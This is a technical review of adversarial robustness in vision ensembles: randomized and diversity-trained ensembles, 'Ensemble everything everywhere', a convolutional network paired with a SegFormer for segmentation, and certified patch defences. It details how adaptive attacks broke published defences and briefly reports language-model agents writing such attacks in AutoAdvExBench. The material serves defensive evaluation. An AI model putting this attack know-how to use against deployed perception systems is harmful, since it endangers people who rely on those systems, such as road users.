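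A joint white-box attack on the transformer and BiT succeeded on 91.8 percent of the images on ImageNet, 74.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84.4 percent on CIFAR-100. Mahmood and colleagues give an example of faulty reasoning that leads to a lower estimate for ImageNet, because it assumes that the attacker computes the change to the image on one model only. An attack that always fooled the transformer also fooled BiT on 26.3 percent of the images. If the system picks each model half the time, this attack should succeed on (100 + 26.3)/2, or about 63 percent, and the system should keep 37 percent accuracy.

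These figures also limit how often only one of the two models can have failed. If an attack fools both models on a share b of the images, and at most one model on the rest, its success rate can't exceed b + (1 − b)/2. A rate of 91.8 percent therefore means that the attack fooled both models on at least 84 percent of the ImageNet images. The minimum is 48 percent for CIFAR-10 and 69 percent for CIFAR-100. Any rule for combining the models is unlikely to recover many of these images, since neither model had the right label.

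The random pair did much better against attackers who couldn't see inside the models. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits altered images and uses only the resulting labels to adjust the changes. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the pair's accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. Its accuracy on clean images remained high, at 98.2, 92.8 and 85.4 percent respectively. Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who used the pair to label the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a substitute model on those labels and crafted images to fool the substitute. The pair still classified 57 percent of those images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model.

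Part of this gain may come from the random choice itself. A query-based attack searches for small changes that alter the label, but a random system can give different labels to the same image, which makes the feedback unreliable. An attacker could reduce this problem by submitting each image several times. A pair that averages its outputs always gives the same label to the same image, so it wouldn't get this benefit. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test an averaged pair, so their result can't show how well one would withstand queries.

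Choosing a model at random also has a built-in limit. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two models on an image, but no single change fools both. By attacking one model, the attacker still succeeds half the time. On a vehicle that records 30 images per second, about 15 images per second would have errors, and the labels would flicker as the system switched between models.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the usual tests make random ensembles look safer than they are. A standard multi-step attack, even when adapted to the random choice of model, often failed to find changes that worked. An attack designed for such ensembles showed that they were more vulnerable than a single network trained on attacked images. The standard attack can fail because it averages the changes that would fool each model. If one model is fooled by making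 a pixel brighter and the other by making it darker, the average may be close to zero, although either change would succeed half the time. A later study, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), derives the conditions under which random ensembles can help, and their theoretical limits.

### Ensembles trained to be diverse

If random choice isn't enough, another approach is to train the members so that they rarely fail together. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports this in theory by extending the argument for majority votes to attacks. If an attack fools each member independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as members are added. The paper also gives a similar result for members whose failures are only weakly related.

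A joint attack undermines the assumption of independence, because the attacker looks for changes that make the members fail together. The members may fail independently on most changes but share a weakness to a few, and the attacker needs only one. Researchers have been finding such changes since at least 2017, when *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested three systems that each combined several weak defences. Two of the systems had components designed to work together. An attack adapted to each system fooled it with small changes to the images.

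Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make members differ without making them less accurate. Their training method lets every member predict the correct class but encourages the members to give different probabilities to the other classes. For a picture of a cat, one member's second most likely label might be dog and another's might be frog. A change to the picture that pushes the first member towards dog should then have less effect on the second.

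Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested this system and two other ensembles in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One trains each member to divide the classes into two groups in a different way, and the members' combined answers form a code that identifies the class. The other, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. All results are for CIFAR-10, with limits on a scale from 0 to 1.

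| Ensemble | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | 48.4% (limit 0.01) | 0% (limit 0.01) |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% (limit 0.031) | under 5% (limit 0.031) |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% (limit 0.031) |

Most of the apparent robustness of diversity training came from attacks that stopped too early. The original tests used only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a colour value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20 percent, and 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the search from three random starting points lowered accuracy to 7 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered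 image that already fools the ensemble and moves back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

The system with error-correcting codes failed for another reason. Its implementation took logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which hid the direction in which an attack should move. When Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps from the attack's calculation, accuracy fell below 20 percent, and repeated searches aimed at each wrong class brought it below 5 percent. EMPIR, which takes a vote among three networks, was even easier to defeat, and they did it by attacking the average of the networks' probabilities.

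Tramèr and colleagues retested these three defences among a set of thirteen, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original studies had included attacks adapted to the defence, yet the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. The published evidence for these defences was therefore unreliable, though Tramèr and colleagues explicitly leave open that some versions of the ideas behind them, including diversity, might help.

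### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, builds its ensemble from a single network. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then merges the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, does the same for each class across the layers, and then uses the third-highest value for each class. This is meant to stop any one layer from deciding the label with an extreme score.

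In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced the system from the published code and attacked it with a limit of 8/255. The table shows its accuracy on 100 test images as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
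| Multi-step attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaged over the system's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 gained most from computing the images on a version of the system with a plain average and then using them against the real system. CrossMax had made damaging changes hard to find but not rare. In segmentation, a majority vote also responds abruptly or not at all to small changes, so it can defeat a weak search without being any safer. The plain average that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use has a practical advantage, because an ordinary attack can follow how every member affects the result.

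Fort and Lakshminarayanan had other evidence for their claim. Attacks without a size limit produced changes that looked like the target class, such as a cat's features, as often happens with robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues show that attacks on models with little robustness can produce such images too.

Their own report also needed correcting. In the first version, the attack ran in several stages and measured each change from the result of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Some changes were therefore ten times the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

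### The current view

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that defences of this kind, tested only by experiment, have all eventually been broken, except those based on training with attacked images. Two other approaches offer mathematical guarantees, which don't depend on how well the tester searches for attacks. Outside vision, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, describes the evidence on ensembles as mixed. It concludes that an ensemble can improve or weaken robustness, depending on its members, the attack and the test.

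Finding a suitable attack may also be getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that attacks adapted to a defence can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether language models could write such attacks by themselves. One agent broke 75 percent of the simplified defences written as exercises but only 13 percent of the real ones, while a stronger model broke 21 percent of the real ones. Language models have become far more capable since those results were published in March 2025, so today's share is probably higher. A defence that survives only because no expert has spent a week attacking it now offers less protection than it did in 2020.

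### What a fair test of a segmentation ensemble requires

The attack should target the merged output, including the combining rule and any gate, rather than the sum of the members' losses. Suppose an attack has already cut the SegFormer's probability for the true class to 0.01, while the convolutional network still gives it 0.9. Cutting 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the SegFormer's loss but lowers the average probability only from 0.455 to 0.450. An attack on the summed losses can therefore make little progress because it keeps raising the loss of a member it has already fooled. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in many tests, where even finding the highest possible loss might not have produced a successful attack.

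The test should also include attacks on each member alone, because a search against the whole ensemble can miss attacks that work, as it did with the mixture of image classifiers described earlier. For each image, the reported score should come from the most damaging of several attacks, as in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. Those attacks should differ substantially, since three slight variations on the same multi-step search add little. If the ensemble votes or chooses a member at random, the testers should also compute attacks on a version that averages the members' outputs, then try those attacks on the real ensemble.

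Several checks can reveal a search that is too weak. One is to keep adding steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling. Another is to allow changes so large that any defence must fail. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The ensemble with error-correcting codes still appeared to classify nearly 40 percent of the images correctly, which shows that the search had missed successful attacks, although the ensemble's designers took the falling accuracy as evidence of real robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that testing at a single limit can confuse a failed attack with a robust model, and recommends measuring accuracy over a range of limits. For a patch, the equivalent is to enlarge the region in stages until it covers almost the whole scene.

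Testers can also check the attack on a model with a known weakness. They retrain the last layer of a network so that every test image has a slightly altered version that the network labels differently, then see whether the attack finds it. The attack in the original tests of "Ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded only 60 percent of the time, which would have been a clear warning. To catch the opposite error, an attack that breaks its own rules, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate program to measure the changes and run the original defence. Saving them as ordinary image files would also rule out changes too small to survive rounding.

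Tests of patches need additional controls. The OmniPatch results depend heavily on position, so a test with patches only at the centre may miss the worst case. Each position also needs its own random-noise control. The test images must be ones that neither the networks nor the patch was trained on, and the PIDNet scores suggest that the two patch studies didn't meet this condition.

The scores should then show whether the ensemble improves on its members. This requires attacking each member alone with equally thorough attacks designed for it, and counting the pixels outside the patch where all the members fail on the same altered image. Adding up errors from different attacks wouldn't show whether one image can fool every member, because the members might fail on different images. It is also useful to compare the ensemble with a single network trained on attacked images, since such a network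 beat the random ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested.

Ensembles need a separate score for each type of attacker. On CIFAR-10, the random pair tested by Mahmood and colleagues kept 57 percent accuracy against an attacker with a substitute model and at most 26 percent against one with full access. A manufacturer might care about the first figure if outsiders can't obtain its networks, but the second is a better measure of whether the ensemble's members share a weakness.

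## A convolutional network and a transformer tested together on both threats

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested their proposed pair under noise and under a joint attack computed on the merged output. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on whether a convolutional network and a SegFormer can make up for each other's weaknesses. They present the results as curves with a short description and no table of values, but the scores they report for single models help fill in some of the missing numbers.

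### Eight pairs and two errors

Four convolutional networks served as the attack-resistant model f₁: DeepLabV3-ResNet, DeepLabV3-MobileNet, BiSeNet-R101 and DDRNet23. The researchers paired each with SegFormer-B0 and with SegFormer-B1 as f₂, giving eight pairs. They merged the softmax outputs as g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂ and repeated the tests for different values of γ.

Each error compares the pair with the specialist for one threat. If A_in is the accuracy inside the noisy area and A_out the accuracy outside the attacked region, then

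natural error = (A_in(f₂) − A_in(g)) / A_in(f₂)

adversarial error = (A_out(f₁) − A_out(g)) / A_out(f₁).

A negative error means that the pair beats the specialist. The natural damage was Gaussian noise covering half of the image on average (r = 0.5). For the adversarial error, the researchers ran five successive attacks with a limit of 16/255 and accumulated the mislabelled pixels. They computed these attacks on the ensemble itself, separately for each value of γ.

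These definitions fix both ends of every curve. The natural error is zero when the SegFormer has all the weight, leaving only the SegFormer's own adversarial error, and the adversarial error is zero when the convolutional network has all the weight, leaving only that network's own natural error. The table gives estimates of the nonzero errors, calculated from the single-model scores that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report. The attack columns use three successive attacks instead of five, so the actual curves will end at somewhat different values.

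| Pair | Natural error of f₁ alone, severity 3 | Natural error of f₁ alone, severity 5 | Adversarial error of f₂ alone, 100 by 100 region | Adversarial error of f₂ alone, 200 by 200 region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet, SegFormer-B0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet, SegFormer-B1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet, SegFormer-B0 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
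| DeepLabV3-ResNet, SegFormer-B1 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| BiSeNet-R101, SegFormer-B0 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| BiSeNet-R101, SegFormer-B1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DDRNet23, SegFormer-B0 | 0.49 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |
| DDRNet23, SegFormer-B1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | not reported | not reported |

The description of the ensemble experiment omits the severity of the noise and the size of the attacked region. Judging by the scales of the plots, the noise was probably of medium strength. The axis marks for natural error stop at 0.5 for the DeepLabV3 and BiSeNet pairs and at 0.6 for the DDRNet23 pairs. At severity 5, the error would start at 0.61 for DeepLabV3-ResNet with SegFormer-B1 and at 0.68 for DDRNet23 with SegFormer-B1, both beyond those marks. At severity 3, all eight pairs would fit.

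### The result near γ = 0.4

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report that at some values of γ, such as 0.4, the pair keeps most of the convolutional network's robustness to attack while its natural error falls considerably. This is clearest when f₁ is one of the two DeepLabV3 models. In those pairs, the natural error already falls slightly before the adversarial error begins to rise.

Averaging the two models can be compared with picking one of them at random for each image. Suppose a system picks SegFormer-B1 for 40 percent of the images and DeepLabV3-ResNet for the rest. Using the table's values for severity 3 and the larger region, its natural error would be 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.20. Its adversarial error would be at most about 0.4 × 0.77, or 0.31, because neither model can do worse than it does under the strongest attack on it alone. As the SegFormer's share grew from zero, any gain in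 robustness to noise would come with a loss of robustness to attack. The DeepLabV3 pairs improve under noise at first without any visible loss under attack, so averaging does more than interpolate between the two models' errors.

Averaging with a well-chosen γ also gave the pair a lower error on undamaged images than the member that is more accurate on them. The researchers don't say whether the γ that works best on undamaged images is also the one that best balances the two threats.

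### Which model does γ favour?

The paper's formula and text are inconsistent about what γ does. In the printed formula, γ is the weight of the attack-resistant model f₁, so raising it should make the pair more robust to attack and less robust to noise. According to the text, raising γ has the opposite effect, which would be true if γ were the weight of the SegFormer.

| | γ as in the formula | γ as in the description |
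|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network's weight at γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| SegFormer's weight at γ = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Natural error as γ rises | rises from zero | falls to zero |
| Adversarial error as γ rises | falls to zero | rises from zero |
| Can the convolutional network outweigh a SegFormer that is certain of a wrong class at γ = 0.4? | never | yes, with a margin above 0.67 |

The margin condition supports the description. If the convolutional network had a weight of only 0.4, it could correct the SegFormer at an attacked pixel only if its margin were more than 1.5 times the SegFormer's lead for the wrong class. Even a margin of 0.9 would be enough only where that lead was below 0.6. The pair could then keep most of its robustness only if the SegFormer usually had low confidence in its wrong labels under attack. With a weight of 0.6, the convolutional network's margin only has to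 exceed two thirds of the SegFormer's lead, which makes the reported result much easier to explain.

The margin condition also explains why the adversarial error stays low at first. While the SegFormer's share is small, the convolutional network needs only a small margin, so the SegFormer should do little harm under attack. The harm should grow quickly as its share approaches one half. This matches the description if γ is the SegFormer's weight.

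The contradiction may have arisen because the researchers renamed the models at some point without updating every sentence or plot. In explaining the two errors, the journal version describes f₁ and f₂ as the best models for natural and adversarial robustness respectively, which reverses their roles. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues had the order right in a preprint version. If f₁ were the SegFormer, the formula and the description would agree. Swapped labels on the two error curves are a less likely cause, because the adversarial scale runs up to 1 and the natural scale only to 0.5 or 0.6, which fits the errors in the table above.

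The balanced pair therefore most likely gave 60 percent of the weight to the convolutional network and 40 percent to the SegFormer. This is an inference, because the argument from margins depends on how confident the SegFormer was at attacked pixels, which the paper doesn't report. The line of code that mixes the two outputs, in the repository the paper links to, would show which weighting was used. A simpler check is to run the experiment at γ = 0 and see which of the two errors is zero. Anyone who puts γ = 0.4 into the formula as printed would give the larger weight to the SegFormer, which attacks fool more easily.

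### What the result implies about confidence

With a weight of only 0.4, the SegFormer can't correct DeepLabV3's most confident mistakes. The large fall in natural error therefore suggests that DeepLabV3 is often unsure at the pixels where noise makes it wrong. A fixed weight depends on this pattern of confidence, and nobody had shown that it would occur in networks without special training against attacks. The evidence is indirect, but recording the margins of both models at noisy and attacked pixels would test for the pattern directly and show whether another fixed weight might do better.

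It is less clear why the effect was stronger with DeepLabV3 than with the other convolutional networks. Accuracy under attack can't be the whole reason, because BiSeNet-R101 was about as accurate. When Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested single models with three attacks at the 16/255 limit, DeepLabV3-ResNet had an accuracy of 0.43 outside the 200 by 200 region and BiSeNet-R101 had 0.42. With the smaller region, both had 0.58. DeepLabV3 may have larger margins at the attacked pixels it still labels correctly, or smaller leads at the noisy pixels it gets wrong.

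### Better balance or the best on both threats?

Alone, DeepLabV3-ResNet has an adversarial error of zero and a natural error of about 0.33 relative to SegFormer-B1, at severity 3. SegFormer-B1 alone has a natural error of zero and an adversarial error of about 0.77 with the larger region. The paper reports no values at γ = 0.4, but as an illustration, suppose a pair had errors of 0.15 and 0.05. Its larger error would be less than half of DeepLabV3-ResNet's and about a fifth of SegFormer-B1's. This would be a better balance than either model alone for a vehicle that might face either threat.

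But the pair in this example would still be worse than the SegFormer under noise and worse than DeepLabV3 under attack. To match both specialists, both of its errors would have to be zero or less at the same γ. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues don't claim that the pair achieves this. They say it reduces the natural error with robustness to attack "largely preserved", and they call the result a positive trade-off. Their findings support the claim that the pair is better balanced, but not that it is as good as the best member on each threat.

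Relative errors can also hide which pair is most accurate, because the adversarial error compares each pair with its own convolutional network. DeepLabV3-MobileNet kept an accuracy of only 0.33 outside the larger attacked region, so a pair built on it that also scored 0.33 would have an adversarial error of zero, while a pair built on DeepLabV3-ResNet with the same accuracy would have an error of 0.23. Anyone choosing a pair for a vehicle would need to see the accuracies themselves.

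### Noise is the most favourable test

Gaussian noise is the only natural damage in the ensemble experiment. The SegFormers had their largest advantage under this noise, so it leaves the most room for a pair to improve on its convolutional member. The next table shows how much accuracy DeepLabV3-ResNet loses relative to SegFormer-B1 under each kind of damage, calculated from the single-model scores at severity 5.

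| Damage | Shortfall inside the damaged area | Shortfall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 61% | 25% |
| Snow | −6% | 11% |
| Brightness | 2% | 7% |

By the researchers' own measure of natural error, DeepLabV3-ResNet would hardly need a second model to handle snow or brightness. Pairs built on either of two other convolutional networks, BiSeNet-R101 and DDRNet23, would have more to gain, since under brightness BiSeNet-R101 falls short by 19 percent and DDRNet23 by 22 percent.

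The experiment also leaves out accuracy in the intact area around the natural damage. SegFormer-B1 has an advantage there under all three kinds of damage, and errors there may matter most if only a small part of the view is damaged. The natural error is not enough to determine how much of that advantage a pair preserves. Reporting accuracy in the intact area would only require computing a second score on the same predictions.

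### How strong was the attack?

Attacking the merged output at every value of γ was the right choice, but the two models can pull the attack's search in conflicting directions, as Aggarwal and colleagues found. If the search makes less progress against the pair than against the convolutional network alone, the measured adversarial error will be too low.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues don't state the number of steps per attack for the ensemble, although attacks with more steps did more damage to single models. They also don't report how the pair performs against changes computed on the convolutional network alone. Such a test could reveal a stronger attack than the joint search found.

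For the DDRNet23 pairs, the scale for adversarial error apparently extends down to −0.4. A value that low would mean that the pair is 40 percent more accurate under attack than DDRNet23 alone. The benefit could be real, because a single change to the image has to fool two different networks, and DDRNet23 may be easy to improve on. A related version, DDRNet23S, kept an accuracy of only 0.24 outside the larger region. But a joint search that missed successful attacks would produce the same result.

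The way the researchers count errors may put the SegFormer at a disadvantage. In the tests of single models, the SegFormers looked far worse when errors were accumulated over five attacks than when only one attack was used. If the researchers counted only the most damaging single image, the penalty for giving the SegFormer more weight might therefore be smaller, and the best value of γ could change. The best γ could also differ for a printed patch, since the attacks in this experiment were limited in size.

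### Missing comparisons

All eight pairs combine a convolutional network with a SegFormer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of combining different architectures from the benefit of averaging any two models. Kirscher and colleagues found that averaging five networks of the same design gave a large improvement on corrupted images, so pairing DeepLabV3-ResNet with DeepLabV3-MobileNet might produce some of the same fall in natural error. A pair of SegFormers would show whether averaging alone makes a joint attack harder.

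Another missing comparison is with a single larger model. The computation spent on a second network could instead go to a larger SegFormer or a network with better pretraining. BiSeNet-R101, which is already in the experiment, is also a strong alternative to the pair. It nearly matches DeepLabV3-ResNet under attack, and at the highest noise severity it is more accurate than DeepLabV3-ResNet both inside and outside the noise. On undamaged images, a pair of DeepLabV3-ResNet and SegFormer-B1 would have to beat its better member by 1.4 points to equal BiSeNet-R101.

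Better training might also reduce the need for a second model. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer models on images with altered textures. With one exception, these models withstood a one-step attack on Cityscapes images better than models trained on the original images. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest training on images with local changes. Cutout, for example, blanks out part of each training image, and CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image. The models in their study had only conventional training, so a fair comparison would include a SegFormer and a convolutional network trained in these ways, each tested alone.

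### Would the result hold for other models and images?

The benchmark uses ready-made weights and tests only one trained copy of each model, so another copy of the same architecture might respond differently. Across the trained models in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, robustness scores varied slightly more for DeepLabV3+ than for SegFormer, and often varied more under attack than under natural corruption. This matters for the pair because its resistance to attack comes mainly from the convolutional member. The benchmark averages the natural tests over five runs, which accounts for the random placement of the noise but not for differences between training runs.

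All the results come from the 500 Cityscapes validation images, and the researchers apparently chose γ = 0.4 from the curves for those same images. The resulting bias is probably small within Cityscapes, because they chose only one number and had 500 images. A larger risk is that the best γ depends on the camera, the noise or the attack. A stricter test would choose γ on one set of images, fix it, and then measure all the errors on street scenes from another dataset, with kinds of damage not used to choose it. If the best γ varied a lot between datasets, a manufacturer couldn't rely on one setting.

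No replication of the experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. OmniPatch would suit an extension, since it targets both kinds of network.

Wu ran the closest later test of combined experts under localized natural damage, using a detector that merges colour and infrared images. Wu used the same mask formula to damage part of each image in a dataset of aerial vehicle images. The table shows how much of its clean score each version kept when blur covered a patch at the centre, averaged over five runs.

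| Version | 25% of the image blurred | 50% of the image blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Experts with equal weights | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Experts with a learned gate | 98.2% | 97.0% |

Equal weights gave most of the improvement over the basic detector, and the gate added 0.8 and 1.3 points. The gate's advantage over equal weights was smaller here than when damage covered the whole image, which Wu attributes to the gate's reliance on whole-image statistics. This is a reason to compare any learned gate for a segmentation pair with a well-chosen fixed γ before accepting the extra complexity. However, Wu did not test attacks, and detecting vehicles is a different task from labelling every pixel.

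## Majority votes with a provable guarantee against patches

A proof can cover every patch up to a stated size, whereas an attack test, such as the one on the SegFormer pair, covers only the patches tried. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, which gives such a proof for individual pixels. A single segmentation model labels several copies of the image, each with a different part hidden, and the method takes a majority vote among the results. A patch can influence only the copies in which some of it is visible.

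### How demasked smoothing works

The method divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest patch it has to withstand, then makes several partly masked copies of the image. With five copies, the first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows 2, 7, 12 and so on, and every column is visible in exactly one copy. Each copy shows about a fifth of the image.

An inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures with plausible content, reconstructs the hidden parts of each copy. The segmentation model labels the five reconstructed images, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes. Neither model needs retraining. The inpainting model must work on each copy separately, because using the other copies as input might spread traces of the patch to all five.

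A patch no wider than a column overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, which are visible in different copies. It can therefore change at most two of the five votes at any pixel.

### The proof

Let K be the number of copies and T the largest number that an allowed patch can touch. By the theorem, if K is at least 2T + 1 and all K copies give a pixel the same label, no allowed patch can change that label.

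Suppose all K copies label a pixel as road. Adding a patch leaves at least K − T copies unchanged. The two models receive the same input for those copies and produce the same output, so at least K − T votes for road remain and at most T can move to another label. Since K is at least 2T + 1, K − T is at least T + 1, and road still wins. This holds whatever the patch's colours and whatever the attacker knows.

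With five copies and T = 2, a patch can change at most two votes, so a 5–0 vote for road can fall only to 3–2. If one copy had already voted for fence, a 4–1 vote could become 2–3 and the label would change. All five copies must therefore agree for the label to be guaranteed. In general, a label is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than 2T votes, because each vote that switches to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. With nine copies, a 7–2 vote would be enough, but each copy would show only a ninth of the image.

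If the vote on the camera's image is unanimous, the same scene without a patch must get the same label, because replacing the patch with the original pixels is itself a change no larger than a patch. The vehicle can therefore verify the label without seeing the clean image. However, an attacker who changes one or two votes can prevent this verification, even though the label stays right. To keep the proof available on attacked images, Yatsura and colleagues allow for two patches, which takes nine copies. They tested this only for patches covering 0.1 percent of the image, where 42 percent of the pixels in ADE20K were both certified and correct.

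### Raising an alert instead of recovering the label

Certified recovery, the version described so far, keeps a pixel's label the same under attack. Certified detection allows the label to change but guarantees an alert at that pixel if it does. Detection outputs the model's labels for the unmasked image, so accuracy on clean images stays the same.

For detection, each copy hides one vertical strip and shows everything else. The strips overlap enough that every allowed patch lies entirely within at least one strip. For a patch up to 50 pixels wide, for example, strips 100 pixels wide can start every 51 pixels, which takes 40 copies for a Cityscapes image. The system accepts a label only where the predictions for all the copies match the prediction for the original image.

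Suppose all the masked copies give the label road at some pixel of the clean image. When a patch appears, the copy that hides it still gives road. If the patch changes the label predicted from the unmasked image to fence, the two labels disagree and the system raises an alert. Detection needs only one unaffected copy rather than a majority, so the masks can hide much less of the scene. But an attacker can trigger alerts deliberately, which might be enough to stop a car. The guarantee also applies only to pixels where the copies agreed before the attack, and a vehicle can't check this once a patch may be present.

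### Certified pixels and lost accuracy

Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff-10K, another collection of varied scenes. The patch covered 0.5 percent of the image for recovery and 1 percent for detection. In the table, a false alert is an alert at a correctly labelled pixel of a clean image.

| Images | Model | mIoU without defence | mIoU with recovery | Certified and correct, recovery | Certified and correct, detection | False alerts, detection |
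|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | BEiT-B | 53.08 | 24.92 | 46.22% | 63.55% | 20.04% |
| ADE20K | Swin-B | 48.13 | 22.43 | 46.14% | 61.44% | 20.31% |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | 44.39 | 19.17 | 44.90% | 60.57% | 20.08% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | PSPNet | 37.76 | 21.94 | 29.51% | 47.09% | 21.43% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | DeepLabV3 | 37.81 | 23.12 | 28.71% | 46.55% | 21.89% |

Recovery lowers mIoU on clean images by 39 to 57 percent, far too much for ordinary driving. Detection doesn't reduce accuracy, but it raises so many false alerts that a car couldn't brake for each one. The transformers BEiT-B and Swin-B certify slightly more pixels than the convolutional PSPNet. Although attention is a weakness under attack, it can't spread the effect of a patch in a copy of the image that doesn't contain the patch.

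The certified pixels belong mostly to large, common classes. With BEiT-B, recovery certifies 46 percent of pixels, but an average of only 13 percent of each class's area. The problem is worst for small objects. A distant pedestrian narrower than a column is visible in only one or two of the five copies, and the inpainting model will probably fill the gap in the others with road. The vote then removes the pedestrian even when there is no attack.

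The share of certified pixels can also make a useless system look good. Yatsura and colleagues tried a version that left most of each copy black. The segmentation model usually labelled the black areas as wall. Walls are common in ADE20K, so 28 percent of pixels were certified and correct even though the mIoU was only 0.42 out of 100.

The certified share depends heavily on the quality of the inpainting. In a test with Swin on 200 images, it fell from 47 to 32 percent with a weaker inpainting model, and to 19 percent when the hidden columns were filled with black instead. Inpainting has improved since 2022, so a current model might give better results. With BEiT-B, masking rows gave a certified share of only 32 percent, against 46 percent for columns, even though a patch can touch equally few masked copies either way. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that a vertical strip usually crosses most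 of the background, whereas a horizontal one may show only sky.

The guarantee covers only patches up to the chosen size. A limit of 0.5 percent of a Cityscapes image allows a square of about 102 by 102 pixels, and the patches that Shekhar and colleagues used cover almost four times that area. A patch wider than a column can touch three copies and turn a 5–0 vote into 2–3. When a car halves its distance to a billboard, the billboard covers about four times as much of the image, so a patch within the limit from far away may exceed it close up. As Yatsura and colleagues raised the limit to 2 percent, recovery worsened slowly, while detection still worked well at 5 percent.

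Certifying ADE20K's 2,000 validation images for recovery took about 1.2 hours on five graphics cards, or roughly 11 seconds per image on one card. The copies can run in parallel, and Yatsura and colleagues argue that enough hardware would make live video possible, but they didn't demonstrate this.

### Why the proof fails for an ordinary ensemble

In an ordinary ensemble, every member receives the whole image, including the patch, so T equals K and the condition K ≥ 2T + 1 can't hold. Adding members doesn't help, because the patch reaches each new one too. A convolutional member may resist many patches in practice, but the counting argument doesn't rule out a patch that fools every member at once. The same is true of a weighted average such as the SegFormer pair.

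Networks with small receptive fields offer another way to limit a patch's reach. If each label depends only on a 7 by 7 window, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels can affect an area of at most 106 by 106. Every label outside that area is safe without a vote. But a window that small gives too little context, and ordinary networks use much larger ones. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, each feature in a ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the images it usually classifies. A patch covering 3 percent of the image corrupted another 24.5 percent of the network's local predictions on ImageNet.

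### Members that see different regions

The proof does not require one model to label all the copies. Five separately trained networks, some SegFormers and some convolutional, could each receive a different set of columns. As long as no network receives another's columns, a patch still reaches at most two of the five. The SegFormer pair could also serve as the single model that labels every copy, with roughly twice the computation for segmentation. Either design would combine different architectures with a guarantee, but nobody appears to have tested one for segmentation.

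The guarantee requires giving each vote less context. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) measured the effect of this restriction for image classification on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. Each vote used a single column of the image, and the patch measured 5 by 5 pixels. If a column is s pixels wide, the patch can touch s + 4 of the 32 possible columns.

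| Width of visible column | Votes a patch can touch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 32 | 72.30% | 50.94% |
| 4 | 8 of 32 | 83.66% | 57.36% |
| 7 | 11 of 32 | 89.12% | 54.14% |

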